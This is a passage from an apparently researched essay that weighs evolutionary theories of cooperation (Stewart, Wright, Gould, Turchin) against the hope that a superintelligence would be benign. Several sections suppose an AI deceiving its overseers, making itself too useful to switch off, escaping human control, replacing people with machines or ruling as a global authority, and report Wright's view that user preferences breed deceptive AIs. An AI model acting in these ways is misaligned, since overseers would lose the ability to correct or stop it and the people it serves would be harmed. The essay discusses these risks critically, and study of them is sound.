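The pressure on rulers disappears at the global scale. Stewart expects the next step to be a global organisation that brings together nations, ecosystems and technology, but he denies that selection will produce it. At earlier steps, many groups competed, and the more cooperative and adaptable ones replaced the others. Only one global organisation can exist at a time, so selection between groups stops there, as Heylighen and Campbell also noted.

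Competition is already weak before that point, because selection works on large populations and there are few nation states. In the interview, Stewart describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as attempts at a global system that the superpowers in effect vetoed, because they could get what they wanted without one. He adds in *Intentional Evolution* that the remaining steps are too complex to find by trial and error. Complex cells took millions of years and many false starts to evolve by chance.

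So people have to take the next step on purpose. They must notice that they may be part of a developing process, realise that it will go no further unless they drive it, and commit to driving it. Stewart doesn't guarantee that they will, and thinks nuclear war or environmental damage might end human civilisation this century.

This is hard to reconcile with another claim in the 2019 paper, that the process of joining into larger wholes "will repeat itself indefinitely." The two are consistent only if the second claim means that cooperation will still offer gains at every scale, not that the process that used to turn those gains into organisations will continue.

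Stewart also overstates his case when he claims that humanity must follow the trajectory if it wants above all to survive and thrive, and that this is as certain as the need to avoid poison. The trajectory is a record of which organisations beat their rivals, and he explains that a global organisation has no rivals on Earth. He answers that it would eventually have to deal with competing civilisations from other planets and with astronomical events such as the expansion of the sun. The sun will expand, but nobody has evidence of the other civilisations. His case for global government is stronger when it rests on the dangers of war and climate change, which don't depend on the trajectory.

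Stewart's view also undercuts the argument that selection would make a superintelligence benign. He says that the mechanism he uses to explain the long history of cooperation stops working once there is a single global organisation. A superintelligence that came to run the planet alone would be in the same position, with no competitor to replace it if it treated people badly.

### If the manager is a superintelligence

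Stewart doesn't himself conclude from this theory that superintelligence would be benign. The 2019 paper mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as one of the technologies that a global organisation under human government would absorb, and as one of the kinds of intelligence that might spread through the universe. *Human Superintelligence* (Stewart, 2024) is about people. The "recursive self-improvement" in its subtitle means that people examine and improve their own ways of thinking, and then improve the methods they use to do that.

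His theory can still apply to AI in two ways. AI systems could be among the members that people manage, as in the 2019 paper, or a superintelligence could be the manager.

If people are the managers, Stewart's theory implies that they should make good conduct profitable. A government could fine companies that release dangerous systems by more than they save by cutting corners, just as the fine of 0.8 exceeds the 0.7 that a free rider saves. Such a fine would work on a company that cared only about profit. Someone who accepts the theory therefore has a reason to want AI regulation.

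Fining a company is easier than managing a superintelligence directly. Stewart says that management's constraints must be able to "influence without being influenced in return", because otherwise free riders would escape them. A superintelligence that could deceive its overseers or make itself too useful to switch off would influence them strongly. People would then lose the power that management needs, even if the rules still existed.

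Suppose instead that the superintelligence is the manager. RNA needed the cell's chemistry and Kublai needed Chinese farmers, and at first a superintelligence would need people too, to run its power stations and make its chips. But it might not need them for long. In the example, a manager with a 20% cut earns 0.6 from each person's contribution. If a machine could make the same contribution for 0.5, the manager would keep 2.5. Even if people accepted the two-thirds cut, which leaves them no gain, the manager would earn only 2 from each, so a manager that cared only about its income would replace them with machines.

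Competition between several superintelligences wouldn't necessarily help, because it would reward whichever ran the strongest organisation, and that organisation might employ few people or none. People would also be less able to restrain a superintelligence from below than they were to restrain kings. Kings depended on soldiers and taxpayers who could refuse to obey, but a superintelligence with its own machines might not depend on anyone.

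Stewart says that people must constrain a global government so that it can't exploit or dominate them. He also argues that domination would harm the global organisation itself, because it adapts best when its members are free and creative, so it should restrict them as little as possible. This is his best argument that a larger whole would treat its parts well. However, he grants in his 2017 paper that rigid organisations can do better when conditions are predictable, and a superintelligence could probably predict more of the world than we can. It might also get all the variety it needed by running many different versions of itself. The argument therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to treat people well only as long as they contribute something that it can't produce with fewer resources.

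The most hopeful use of Stewart's theory is to train a superintelligence to hold human norms, much as a child in a tribe learns them, so that the norms act as an internal manager. Its good behaviour then wouldn't depend on anyone's power to punish it. But members of Stewart's tribes also maintained their norms by punishing people who lacked them, and a tribe whose norms worked badly could lose out to its neighbours. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would have to keep the norms because it cared about them, and Stewart's theory doesn't explain how to make it care.

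## Wright: non-zero-sum games and The God Test

Stewart asks what makes cooperation benefit each member of a group. Wright, in *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (1999), asks why people have so much more to gain from cooperating now than they had ten thousand years ago. His answer is technology. In a passage that the blog Thingfinder (2011) quotes, he finds one core pattern in human history from the hunter-gatherer village to the present. A new technology lets people gain from dealing with each other in ways that they couldn't before. Social structures then evolve that allow people to realize those gains, and society becomes larger and more complex.

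### A net too big for one family

One of Wright's early cases is the Shoshone of the Great Basin, a dry region in the western United States. Food there was so scattered that a family usually did best to forage alone. But the Shoshone also had nets, hundreds of feet long, for catching jackrabbits. The pattern works like this in their case:

1. The net creates a possible gain. One family can't stretch it out and drive rabbits into it, but a dozen families can, and each ends up with more meat than it could get alone.
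2. The gain is hard to collect. The families have to agree on when and where to hunt, and each has to trust the others to do their share.
3. A social structure solves the problem. When rabbits were plentiful, the families came together under a "rabbit boss" who directed the hunt. Stewart would call him a manager.
4. The families get their meat, and then go back to foraging alone.

The Shoshone cooperated on this scale only while there was something to gain. A large permanent society needs gains that don't run out, and Wright thinks these come mainly from technologies that move information and goods. In a talk recorded in Hyperorg's notes, *Our Non-Zero Future*, he said that technology lets people play non-zero-sum games over greater distances. He also said the game theorist Thomas Schelling had told him that it never makes sense to communicate honestly in a zero-sum game. If your loss is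 my gain, anything useful I tell you hurts me. People have reason to communicate honestly only where their interests overlap, so Wright isn't surprised that information technology and complex societies grew up together.

Messages alone aren't enough for cooperation, since a stranger who writes to you can still cheat you. Experimental Theology's *Game Theory and the Kingdom of God* (2006) identifies trust as the main issue in these encounters, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. Money solves part of this problem, because a seller paid in coins doesn't have to rely on the buyer to return a favour next year.

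Wright also argues that the new arrangements spread because a society has to adopt new technologies to stay strong, and those that refuse fall behind their neighbours. Rulers often have a motive to refuse, because a technology that lets more people profit also gives those people more power. Wright's theory of mutual gain therefore depends partly on rivalry between societies, including war.

### Both sides can lose

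In the Hyperorg notes, Wright defines non-zero-sumness as "a correlation of fortunes for better or worse." Reviewers tend to leave out the "or worse." Publishers Weekly's *Nonzero the Logic of Human Destiny* explains the term as a kind of win-win situation, and the critic George Scialabba, reviewing Wright's latest book, treats it as another word for "cooperative" (Scialabba 2026). But Wright's own examples include shared losses. In an interview excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, he gives the example of doubles tennis, in which partners win or lose each point together. His purest case is Apollo 13, the spaceship that broke down on its way to the Moon in 1970. The three astronauts had no conflict of interest, because they would either all get home or all die.

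Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Suppose two countries depend on each other so much that each gains an amount *k* if they cooperate and each loses *k* if cooperation breaks down. If the chance that they cooperate is *p*, each can expect

*pk* − (1 − *p*)*k* = (2*p* − 1)*k*.

Each country expects to gain 0.8*k* if *p* is 0.9 and to lose 0.2*k* if *p* is 0.4. New technology that makes the countries depend on each other ten times as much multiplies *k*, and so the expected gain or loss, by ten, but doesn't by itself change *p*.

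Two nuclear powers have a far more non-zero-sum relationship than two tribes with spears, because a war could destroy both. So more and larger non-zero-sum games raise the stakes but don't guarantee the good outcome. Wright argued in *Nonzero* that such games have produced more mutual gain than mutual loss over the long run, which implies that *p*, the probability of the good outcome, has usually been high enough. That record is less comforting when the stakes are very large. If *p* is 0.9, the average result looks excellent, but there is still a one in ten chance of a loss that might leave no survivors.

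### Moral progress and purpose

Wright's view of moral progress follows the same logic. Carnegie Council's *The Evolution of God* (2010) summarizes the thesis of his book on the history of religion. A religion whose followers see their relationship with outsiders as zero-sum becomes exclusionist and violent, but when they see that both sides can gain, they adjust their theology to fit.

If that is right, people widen their moral concern partly because they benefit from doing so, and they can narrow it again when they no longer benefit. That would be a weak reason to expect kindness from a superintelligence, which might have nothing to gain from us.

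Wright goes further and asks whether evolution has a purpose. He accepts natural selection and calls himself a materialist. In the passage on Thingfinder, he describes non-zero-sumness as a "nuts-and-bolts, materialist version" of the *élan vital*, the immaterial life force that the philosopher Henri Bergson used to explain evolution. He thinks history has a direction, and that this is at least a clue that there may be a larger purpose behind it.

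The New Republic calls this "mostly hokum" in its review of his latest book, *The God Test*. The reviewer points out that bacteria, worms and algae are still here, that many simple creatures evolved recently, and that many complex ones have died out. Wright had already answered this in the book, in a passage that Finite Ape quotes. He compares the history of life to the growth of a flower and says that we can see it as directional without believing in "spooky immaterial forces." He had answered Gould in more detail in *Nonzero*. According to OpEdNews, he argued there that predators and prey drive each other to become more complex, and that specialists do well by working together.

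The survival of bacteria doesn't refute Wright, because he needs only the most complex forms of life to become more complex. But his answer shows only that a direction to evolution would be compatible with science. The Finite Ape blogger denies that evolution has a direction, arguing that selection adds complexity where it helps and removes it where it doesn't. Cats' brains, for example, shrank when people domesticated them.

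Even if evolution had a purpose, we couldn't infer that superintelligence would be benign without knowing that the purpose included human welfare. Wright doesn't claim to know this.

### AI as an evolutionary threshold

*The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning* (Wright, 2026), published in June, describes the arrival of AI as a major threshold in the planet's history. Wright gives two reasons in a podcast interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). One is that no other new kind of intelligence has ever rivalled human intelligence. The other is that organisation on Earth has grown from cells to animals to societies and now approaches the scale of the whole planet. Wright calls this last stage the "noosphere", a word he borrows from the French priest and palaeontologist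 Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who imagined a planetary brain with human brains as its neurons. Wright expects more and more of the neurons to be AIs.

He also believes that AI systems are themselves products of evolution. A language model starts with random settings, which training adjusts when the model predicts the next word wrongly. After a huge number of corrections, it has a kind of map on which words with similar meanings lie close together, though nobody told it what the words mean. Human brains also have some way of representing meaning, which natural selection took a very long time to produce. Wright concludes that training compresses long stretches of evolution into a few months, and he calls the small changes to the settings "mutations".

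Finite Ape objects that this isn't how training works. Natural selection can only act on variants that already exist, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. In training, a program calculates which way to adjust each setting to reduce the error, then adjusts it. There is no population of models that breed. The objection is correct, and it weakens any argument that AI will be cooperative because training resembles the process that made cells and ants cooperate. Training pushes a model toward whatever its developers measure, which may not be cooperation.

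### Whether Wright expects AI to be well disposed

Wright thinks something like selection acts on AI after training, but he expects it to do harm. Companies compete for users, so they give their models the traits users like. In a passage that Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) quotes, Wright points out that AIs will take on the roles of friends, therapists and legal representatives, whom people expect to shade the truth when that's useful. He concludes that human preferences will encourage "the evolution of deceptive AIs." Finite Ape accepts that companies tune models to please people, and blames this for the flattery of earlier models, but thinks users' feedback has been too infrequent to change them much so far, and notes that wolves took more than a few years to become dogs.

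Wright gives a reason to doubt the insight route, by which a very intelligent machine would see further than its makers and become kinder than they are. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews (2026), he asks why we should expect a language model to be "more enlightened" than we are if it is a crystallization of human thought. This isn't conclusive, because a future system might learn a great deal that its training text doesn't contain. But that knowledge could be about physics or persuasion and leave the machine no kinder.

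So Wright doesn't expect AI to be well disposed by default, but he doesn't predict that it will be hostile either. He told Rozenshtein that people may build a superintelligence with the kind of power once associated with gods, and he leaves open whether they'll manage to build one they know will treat them well. He used to dismiss the idea that AI could take over the planet, but now finds it "hard to rule out completely."

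Of the three authors, Wright is probably the one general readers most associate with the idea that history has a direction, but he doesn't offer it as reassurance about AI. According to the New Republic's review, he expects that without wise governance AI's effects will range from "dangerously destabilizing on a global scale" to as catastrophic as a nuclear war. The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, an introduction to another interview, describes him as not particularly optimistic that humanity will rise to the occasion.

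He does hope the trend will lead people to cooperate with one another against the common danger of AI. In another line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he predicts that people will grow more afraid as AI becomes more powerful, and that they will learn from this fear to work together to control it.

### Good and bad global brains

In *The God Test* Wright writes that it would be great to be part of some global brains and miserable to be part of others. He thinks people need some kind of global brain, because nothing else can realistically protect their interests once AI is powerful. But AI also adds new ways for a global brain to go wrong. Some could lead to a planetary catastrophe, and others "might be fine for the planet, strictly speaking, but very bad for human beings." A global brain could therefore be cooperative without being benign. One danger he discusses, according to Publishers Weekly's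 *The God Test* (2026), is a worldwide authoritarian state under power-hungry people or AI itself.

Some of the harms Wright takes most seriously don't require a machine with its own goals. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus far worse than the one that causes COVID-19, or a program that hacks computers might copy itself from one data centre to the next. Germs and programs cross borders, so no government can protect its citizens from them by regulating only its own companies. This is his main argument for international governance.

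His other argument is about the race to build superintelligence. Suppose that the United States and China both believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the world. The country that is slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before the other finishes, and both have nuclear weapons. The incentive exists even if the belief is false, as long as both governments hold it. Wright takes this argument from a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* that Wright calls the race mentality of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, a "suicidal ideology."

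Wright wants slower AI development and global governance. He avoids the phrase "world government" because it suggests too much central power. He told Rozenshtein that if a single planetary government became totalitarian, it would have no competitors. Stewart and Heylighen run into the same problem. Wright would keep governance as decentralized as possible and let nations keep their say in it. He also thinks formal inspections won't be enough, because a country's AI development is harder to check than its nuclear weapons. Countries on good terms learn much more about each other through ordinary contact, which he calls "organic transparency."

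Wright believes that natural selection gave people a tribal psychology, in which our own side is right and the other side is to blame, and that this makes agreements so hard to reach. He recommends cognitive empathy, which means understanding how things look to someone else without having to share their feelings or agree with them. Mindfulness meditation, the subject with which the book ends, has helped him do this, though he says it isn't the only way. He imagines a Martian deciding which country it would least like to dominate AI. The Martian would notice that the United States has attacked other countries many times since 1979, when, by Wright's account, China last did so. Wright wants Americans to see that their fears about China aren't self-evident to everyone, though he isn't arguing that China should have the power instead.

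### What the critics say

The New Republic's reviewer shares Wright's wish for stronger international institutions but doubts that fear will produce them. The reviewer argues that nuclear weapons have threatened everyone for over eighty years and have made us "neither wiser nor more cooperative." This claim is too strong, since the nuclear powers have signed arms control treaties and haven't used the weapons in war since 1945. Wright uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of successful cognitive empathy, because Kennedy and Khrushchev found a way out that both could accept.

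Finite Ape has a better argument against the comparison. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses little in peacetime if its rival gives them up too. But a country or company that stops improving AI gives up profits and useful tools every day, so it is constantly tempted to continue in secret. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the reward for defecting is larger and comes sooner. An agreement may still be possible, but goodwill wouldn't be enough without some way to detect and punish cheating.

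Several reviewers wanted more detail on how to get there. Publishers Weekly calls the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions overly simplistic. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, who has meditated for about twenty years and agrees with Wright about meditation, still finds the advice underwhelming next to the talk of cosmic importance. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) objects from the left that Wright accommodates AI when skepticism, resistance and democratic control are needed. Scialabba agrees with Wright's message but finds the book a little preachy.

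Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* (2026) points out a tension in Wright's hope that AI models could teach people cognitive empathy. He fears that careless use of AI will cause a disaster, but he also wants people to use AI to avoid that disaster. His claim about deception raises a similar problem, since a model that has learned to please its users may be a poor guide to their biases. Bayesian Investor is more hopeful, because companies have so far had good incentives to train models that make users less tribal. Companies could face pressure both to please users and to make them less tribal, and the balance would depend on what customers reward.

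Bayesian Investor also complains that Wright says little in the book about what AIs will want. Wright thinks the outcome depends at least as much on human nature as on the nature of AI. That emphasis is reasonable in a book that aims to change how people behave, but a wise and united humanity could still give a superintelligence goals that nobody intended.

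## Is there a trend toward cooperation, and does selection drive it?

Heylighen, Stewart and Wright explain the growth of cooperation differently, but all accept the argument's first two premises, that cooperation has spread to larger scales over the course of evolution and that selection drove the spread. The first is true in a limited sense. The second is much harder to establish, partly because an evolutionary trend can appear without anything driving it.

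### The major transitions

Most later writers start from the list of major evolutionary transitions that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published in 1995. The evidence for its eight entries varies a great deal.

| Before | After | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate molecules that copy themselves | Groups of molecules inside compartments | Inference |
| Independent genes | Genes linked together in chromosomes | Inference |
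| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes | Inference, with chemical traces in living cells |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus | Strong traces in living cells |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Inference about the origin; comparison of living species |
| Single complex cells | Animals, plants and fungi | Living intermediates, fossils and experiments |
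| Solitary animals | Colonies with workers that don't breed | Living species at many stages |
| Primate groups | Human societies with language | Archaeology and, for the later part, written records |

The first three steps happened before the last common ancestor of everything now alive. Chemists can test whether such steps are possible, but nobody has found a creature left over from the halfway stages. There is better evidence for how the complex cell arose. Mitochondria, which release energy from food in our cells, have their own DNA. It resembles the DNA of certain bacteria, so biologists are confident that mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived alone. As far as anyone can tell, though, this step succeeded only once, and the same seems to be true of sex.

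The evolution of many-celled bodies and animal colonies is easier to study because both arose repeatedly and species at intermediate stages are still alive. Some bees live alone, some share a nest, and a honeybee colony has one queen and thousands of workers that rarely breed.

Human societies fit the list least well. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, the case for including them starts from an analogy between societies and organisms that goes back to Plato and Hobbes. The analogy can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence that the same process produced both.

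The list supports premise 1 as a claim about the largest cooperative wholes, which grew from cells to bodies to colonies and, among humans, to states with over a billion citizens. The list doesn't show that living things in general have become more cooperative. Most organisms are still single cells, and some lineages have become less cooperative. Baker's yeast, for example, descends from fungi with many-celled bodies, and some sweat bees that nest alone have social ancestors.

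### Gould's wall

In 1996 Gould argued that the maximum complexity of living things can rise even if evolution doesn't favor complexity. He compared the history of life to a drunk staggering along the pavement outside a bar, with the bar's wall on his left and a gutter on his right. Each step is as likely to go left as right, but the wall stops him from going further left, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Life also began close to a "left wall", because the first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be. The same reasoning applies to the scale of cooperation.

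A small model with invented numbers shows why the wall matters. Suppose 256 lineages start at level 1, the single cell, which is the lowest possible level. In each round, every lineage moves up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. In one version, moves up and down are equally likely. In the other, selection favours larger scales, so each lineage has a three-in-four chance of moving up. These are the expected numbers after four rounds.

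| Level | Lineages without a push | Lineages with an upward push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 64 | 90 |
| 2 | 64 | 30 |
| 1 | 96 | 28 |
| Average level | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Some lineages reach level 5 in both versions, and the average rises in both. A biologist who knew only that life began at level 1 and later reached level 5 couldn't tell which version had happened. The versions differ at level 1, which empties as the rounds go on if there is a push but otherwise stays the most crowded. This is why Gould emphasized bacteria, which have remained simple for billions of years and still vastly outnumber everything else.

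Even in a passive trend, selection may have favoured every increase in cooperation where it happened, as long as it favoured decreases about as often elsewhere. But then there is no general pressure toward cooperation that would also act on something new, such as a machine.

In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea described three tests for telling the two kinds of trend apart. The first is whether the minimum rises, as it does in the pushed version of the model. The second compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages well away from the wall, where nothing blocks a move down. Increases should outnumber decreases if there is a push, and the two should be about equally common if there isn't. The third looks at the distribution within smaller groups of related species far from the wall. If a push acts everywhere, these distributions should be lopsided in the same way as that of life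 as a whole, with a long tail toward the high end. If only the wall causes the lopsidedness, the smaller groups should not show it.

Life as a whole fails the minimum test, since bacteria still exist. That rules out a strong push on every lineage, but not a push on only some. McShea had also compared the backbones of fossil mammals with those of their descendants, using differences between vertebrae as a measure of complexity, and found no general tendency for complexity to increase.

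Backbones have little to do with cooperation, but in 2007 Jonathan Marcot and McShea studied a more relevant question, whether organisms tend to combine into larger wholes more often than such wholes loosen. There have been too few major transitions for statistics, so they used smaller changes in how fully the parts of a body or colony had become a single individual. Most of their analyses gave no good reason to reject the hypothesis that increases and decreases were equally likely. This is evidence against a strong bias toward combining, but a test like theirs could easily miss a weak bias acting over a very long time.

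### Whether a mechanism is enough

Stewart agrees with Gould that selection doesn't favour complexity as such. He also accepts, following the philosopher Karl Popper and the essayist Nassim Taleb, that anyone who projects a trend into the future must say what causes it and make the claim testable. He argues that his theory of management meets both conditions.

He also blames the profession for some of the resistance. Citing the philosopher Michael Ruse, he says that the founders of modern evolutionary theory left progress out in the 1940s to make their field respectable, even though most of them believed in it. If so, biologists may have dismissed progress too early, but that isn't evidence that it happens.

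Stewart's mechanism is a reply to people who think a driven trend toward cooperation is impossible, but not to Gould, who thought a push was unnecessary. Gould could accept everything Stewart says about management and treat it as an account of how a lineage moves up when it does. To establish that the trend is driven, Stewart would have to show that lineages away from the wall move up more often than down.

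Stewart does have an explanation for why some bacteria have not joined larger wholes. In *A Wider Perspective on Evolution*, he points out that many have, including the ancestors of mitochondria and the bacteria in our intestines and in the roots of beans and peas. He thinks the rest stayed out because cells can coordinate only by touching each other, and a clump of touching cells is too big for the tiny gaps between soil particles where many bacteria live.

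This is plausible, but it makes Stewart's theory harder to test. He can explain cells that join together by the gains from cooperation, and cells that don't by the lack of a practical form of management, even though the gains were there. The theory fits both outcomes, which is the fault Popper found in theories of history. Stewart could avoid it by predicting in advance which bacteria should have joined together and which shouldn't.

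He also expects human organisations to absorb free-living bacteria eventually. We already grow some to make cheese and yoghurt, and destroy or control those that harm us. Stewart counts this as a step in the integration of life, but the bacteria have no say in it. A superintelligence that integrated humans on the same terms would keep those it found useful and destroy or control those that harmed it, which is far from benign.

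Andrew Smith, in *Evolution's Quiver*, agrees with Stewart that cooperation drives progress, but thinks evolution only sometimes leads to it. He compares bacteria to bicycles, which remained popular after the invention of the car because they are cheaper and can go where cars can't. He also warns that a process that favors only immediate improvements can get stuck, just as cities built around the car are hard to change even where trains would serve them better.

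Smith does offer some evidence that once a society gets past a simple stage, it tends either to develop further or to lose out to others that have. Complex societies of independent cells don't exist outside bodies, the loose networks of molecules that probably preceded cells have disappeared, and most human bands and tribes are gone too. The human case supports him best because we know that the small societies existed, while he acknowledges that the missing societies of cells may never have existed.

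### Yeast in a test tube

The best evidence that selection drives the trend comes from multicellular life. According to Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*, researchers estimate that it has arisen independently at least 25 times, and the biologist Richard Grosberg has argued that it should be fairly easy to evolve. That is too many times to be a fluke, but most of these lineages went no further than simple clusters or threads, and large bodies with many kinds of specialised cell are much rarer.

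In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) observed the first step toward multicellularity in ten genetically identical populations of single-celled baker's yeast, grown in tubes of nutrient broth. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the lowest hundredth of the liquid to fresh broth. After a week they replaced the wait with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clumps of cells sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to reach the next tube. After 60 transfers, many-celled clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. Five populations in a second experiment also evolved clusters.

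The clusters formed when daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers after division, so the cells in a cluster were normally clones. A cell gains no evolutionary advantage by cheating its clones, because a gene that benefits one cell at the others' expense usually harms its own copies.

Ratcliff and colleagues then took yeast from one population and gave different groups 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle. After 35 more transfers, the groups given only 5 minutes sank about 20% faster than the others. Their clusters grew to more than twice the original size before reproducing, which shows that selection was now acting on whole clusters.

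The clusters even had a simple division of labour. Clusters reproduce by breaking, and a cell that died created a weak point, which let a large cluster shed smaller pieces that grew faster. In pieces that contained dead cells, the cell at the break was dead 76% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. The sacrifice was small, since dying cells never made up more than 2% of a cluster.

The experiment shows that selection can produce a first step toward larger wholes within weeks, though the yeast may have had a head start from its many-celled ancestors. But whether selection favoured clusters seems to have depended on the environment. Clusters were 34% fitter than single cells when the researchers selected for sinking, and seemed to be about 10% less fit when they didn't, although the second result was statistically borderline. The researchers chose the environment, and *Oxygen suppression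 of macroscopic multicellularity*, a later study of the same yeast, stresses that selection for sinking isn't meant to copy any particular pressure in nature. For premise 2 to hold, selection in nature would have to favour larger wholes more often than smaller ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

When the researchers stopped selecting snowflake yeast for sinking, no single-celled strain took over during 35 transfers. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, the snowflake form comes from a single mutation that knocks out one gene. Mutations usually break a gene more easily than they repair it, so a lineage might stay many-celled long after that form stopped being useful. This imbalance could produce a trend toward larger wholes even if selection didn't favour them.

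The same work fits poorly with Stewart's prediction that each major step starts with powerful management. The snowflake clusters have no special defences against cheats and don't need them, because each new cluster passes through a single-cell stage, so a mutant and its descendants soon end up in clusters of their own. Stewart could call the shared genes an internal manager, but nothing in the cluster rewards cooperators or punishes free riders.

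*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a similar experiment on ten populations of a different yeast species, one used in dairy production. All ten evolved clusters within about 70 generations, but single-celled free riders persisted. So selection can favour cooperation without getting rid of the free riders that live off it.

### How often parasites evolved

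Selection also makes organisms good at exploiting each other. Weinstein and Kuris (2016), in *Independent origins of parasitism in Animalia*, found that parasitism has evolved independently at least 223 times among animals, in 15 of the major animal groups, whereas earlier estimates were around 60. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Parasites Became So Popular*, they counted an animal as a parasite only if it both lived with its host and fed on it, which excluded mosquitoes and cuckoos. The true number is probably higher than 223, because biologists have studied groups such as mites and flies so little.

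Parasites have done well, too. Known parasitic species may make up 40% of all animal species, and about 90% of them belong to the ten largest parasitic groups. Weinstein and Kuris also found that parasites generally produce new species as readily as their free-living relatives, which counts against the old idea that parasitism is a dead end. Few parasitic lineages seem to have returned to living independently.

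Parasitism has also evolved many times outside the animal kingdom. In *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*, Poulin and Randhawa (2013) report that it has evolved independently hundreds of times among organisms with complex cells, including over 100 times in red algae. They think such transitions probably outnumber every other major change in way of life. They also find that parasites of very different ancestry have converged on six strategies, which suggests that selection has pushed them toward the same solutions.

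The counts of 223 origins of parasitism and 25 of many-celled life don't show that evolution favours exploitation. They use different definitions, and the parasitism count covers only animals while the other covers all life. An organism can also be both many-celled and parasitic. A tapeworm's cells cooperate very closely, and the worm uses that cooperation to feed on its host.

Parasites therefore don't refute premise 1, but they weaken the conclusion people hope to draw from it. A parasite may depend completely on its host and live inside it for years while leaving it worse off, so neither closeness nor dependence guarantees that both sides gain. If selection has produced both partnerships and parasitism many times, we can't tell from the evolutionary record alone which to expect between humans and something new.

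### War and the growth of states

Human history offers more repeated cases than most of the list. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, farming villages arose independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age, and many of those regions later went through similar processes of urban growth. Bigger societies produced more, but in most societies inequality of wealth also grew as people relied more on producing food.

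The human record also comes closest to passing McShea's test of ancestors and descendants. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in the complexity of societies appear to be more common than decreases, as expected if the trend is driven, although some societies expanded and collapsed several times.

Peter Turchin, the son of Principia Cybernetica Project founder Valentin Turchin, has done much of the work on what, if anything, pushed societies to grow. He studies history with mathematical models and large databases, and his explanation relies more on war than on metasystem transitions.

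Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated the spread of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They assumed that the institutions holding a large society together take a lot of resources to maintain, and that societies keep them mainly because societies without them lose wars. In the model, war became more intense as military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread, and was less intense in rugged terrain. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%.

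A model can fit the past well and still have the wrong causes, so the researchers went on to compare it with rivals. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, found that a region's years of farming and its closeness to the Eurasian grasslands, from which mounted warfare spread, both helped to predict large societies.

The widest test is *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022). It used Seshat, a database of world history, to follow 373 societies in 35 areas from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. For each century it measured a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. It then tested 17 possible causes, in over 100,000 combinations, to see which best predicted those measures a century later. The calculation included each society's earlier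 state, so a cause counted only if it improved on the prediction from that state alone.

The combined spread of iron weapons and cavalry had the most support, followed by military technology more generally, the productivity of farming and the time since farming began. Markets, money, irrigation, record-keeping and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing didn't have consistent effects. In a separate paper, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Turchin and colleagues found that war between groups also helps explain why belief in such gods spread.

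These results are a problem for Wright, who gives technologies of trade and communication the leading role. They don't refute him, because the measures are rough. The market measure, for example, records only whether a society had places for trade, not how much people traded. Wright also accepts that rivalry between societies made them adopt useful inventions, which fits the findings well.

The evidence has other limits. Turchin and colleagues use "cause" in a statistical sense, meaning that earlier values of one variable help predict later values of another. An unmeasured factor that promoted both weapons and large states could produce the same pattern. They also use the variety and sophistication of weapons to represent the intensity of war, although they report a correlation above 0.9 with a more direct measure. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the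 field, lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity. Six of them draw on the Seshat database, so they may share any systematic error in it.

If the war explanation is right, premises 1 and 2 are both true of human societies, but they give little reassurance. People cooperated on a larger scale because it helped them to defeat, absorb or hold off other people, which fits Heylighen and Campbell's "clique selfishness" well. Conquest also brought many people into larger societies, and that did not in itself make them better off.

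Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, found little or no evidence that more complex societies were either more or less indiscriminate in killing wartime enemies. The study compared 73 societies, using historical and ethnographic accounts of whom they killed in war. A sample that size could miss a small effect, but the result does not support the idea that societies become more restrained toward outsiders as they grow larger and more organised.

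Cooperation that began in conflict can continue after the conflict ends. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a market, a currency and a court. Institutions that rulers built to pay for armies, such as tax systems, can later pay for schools. But if rivalry drove cooperation, the pressure to cooperate should weaken as rivals disappear, as Stewart expects at the planetary scale.

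### One planet

All of this evidence comes from a single planet, where most of the major transitions happened once or a few times. We can't tell from a single occurrence whether a step was almost inevitable or extraordinarily lucky. One such step was the origin of the complex cell, which appeared only after life had existed for a very long time and which every animal, plant and fungus depends on.

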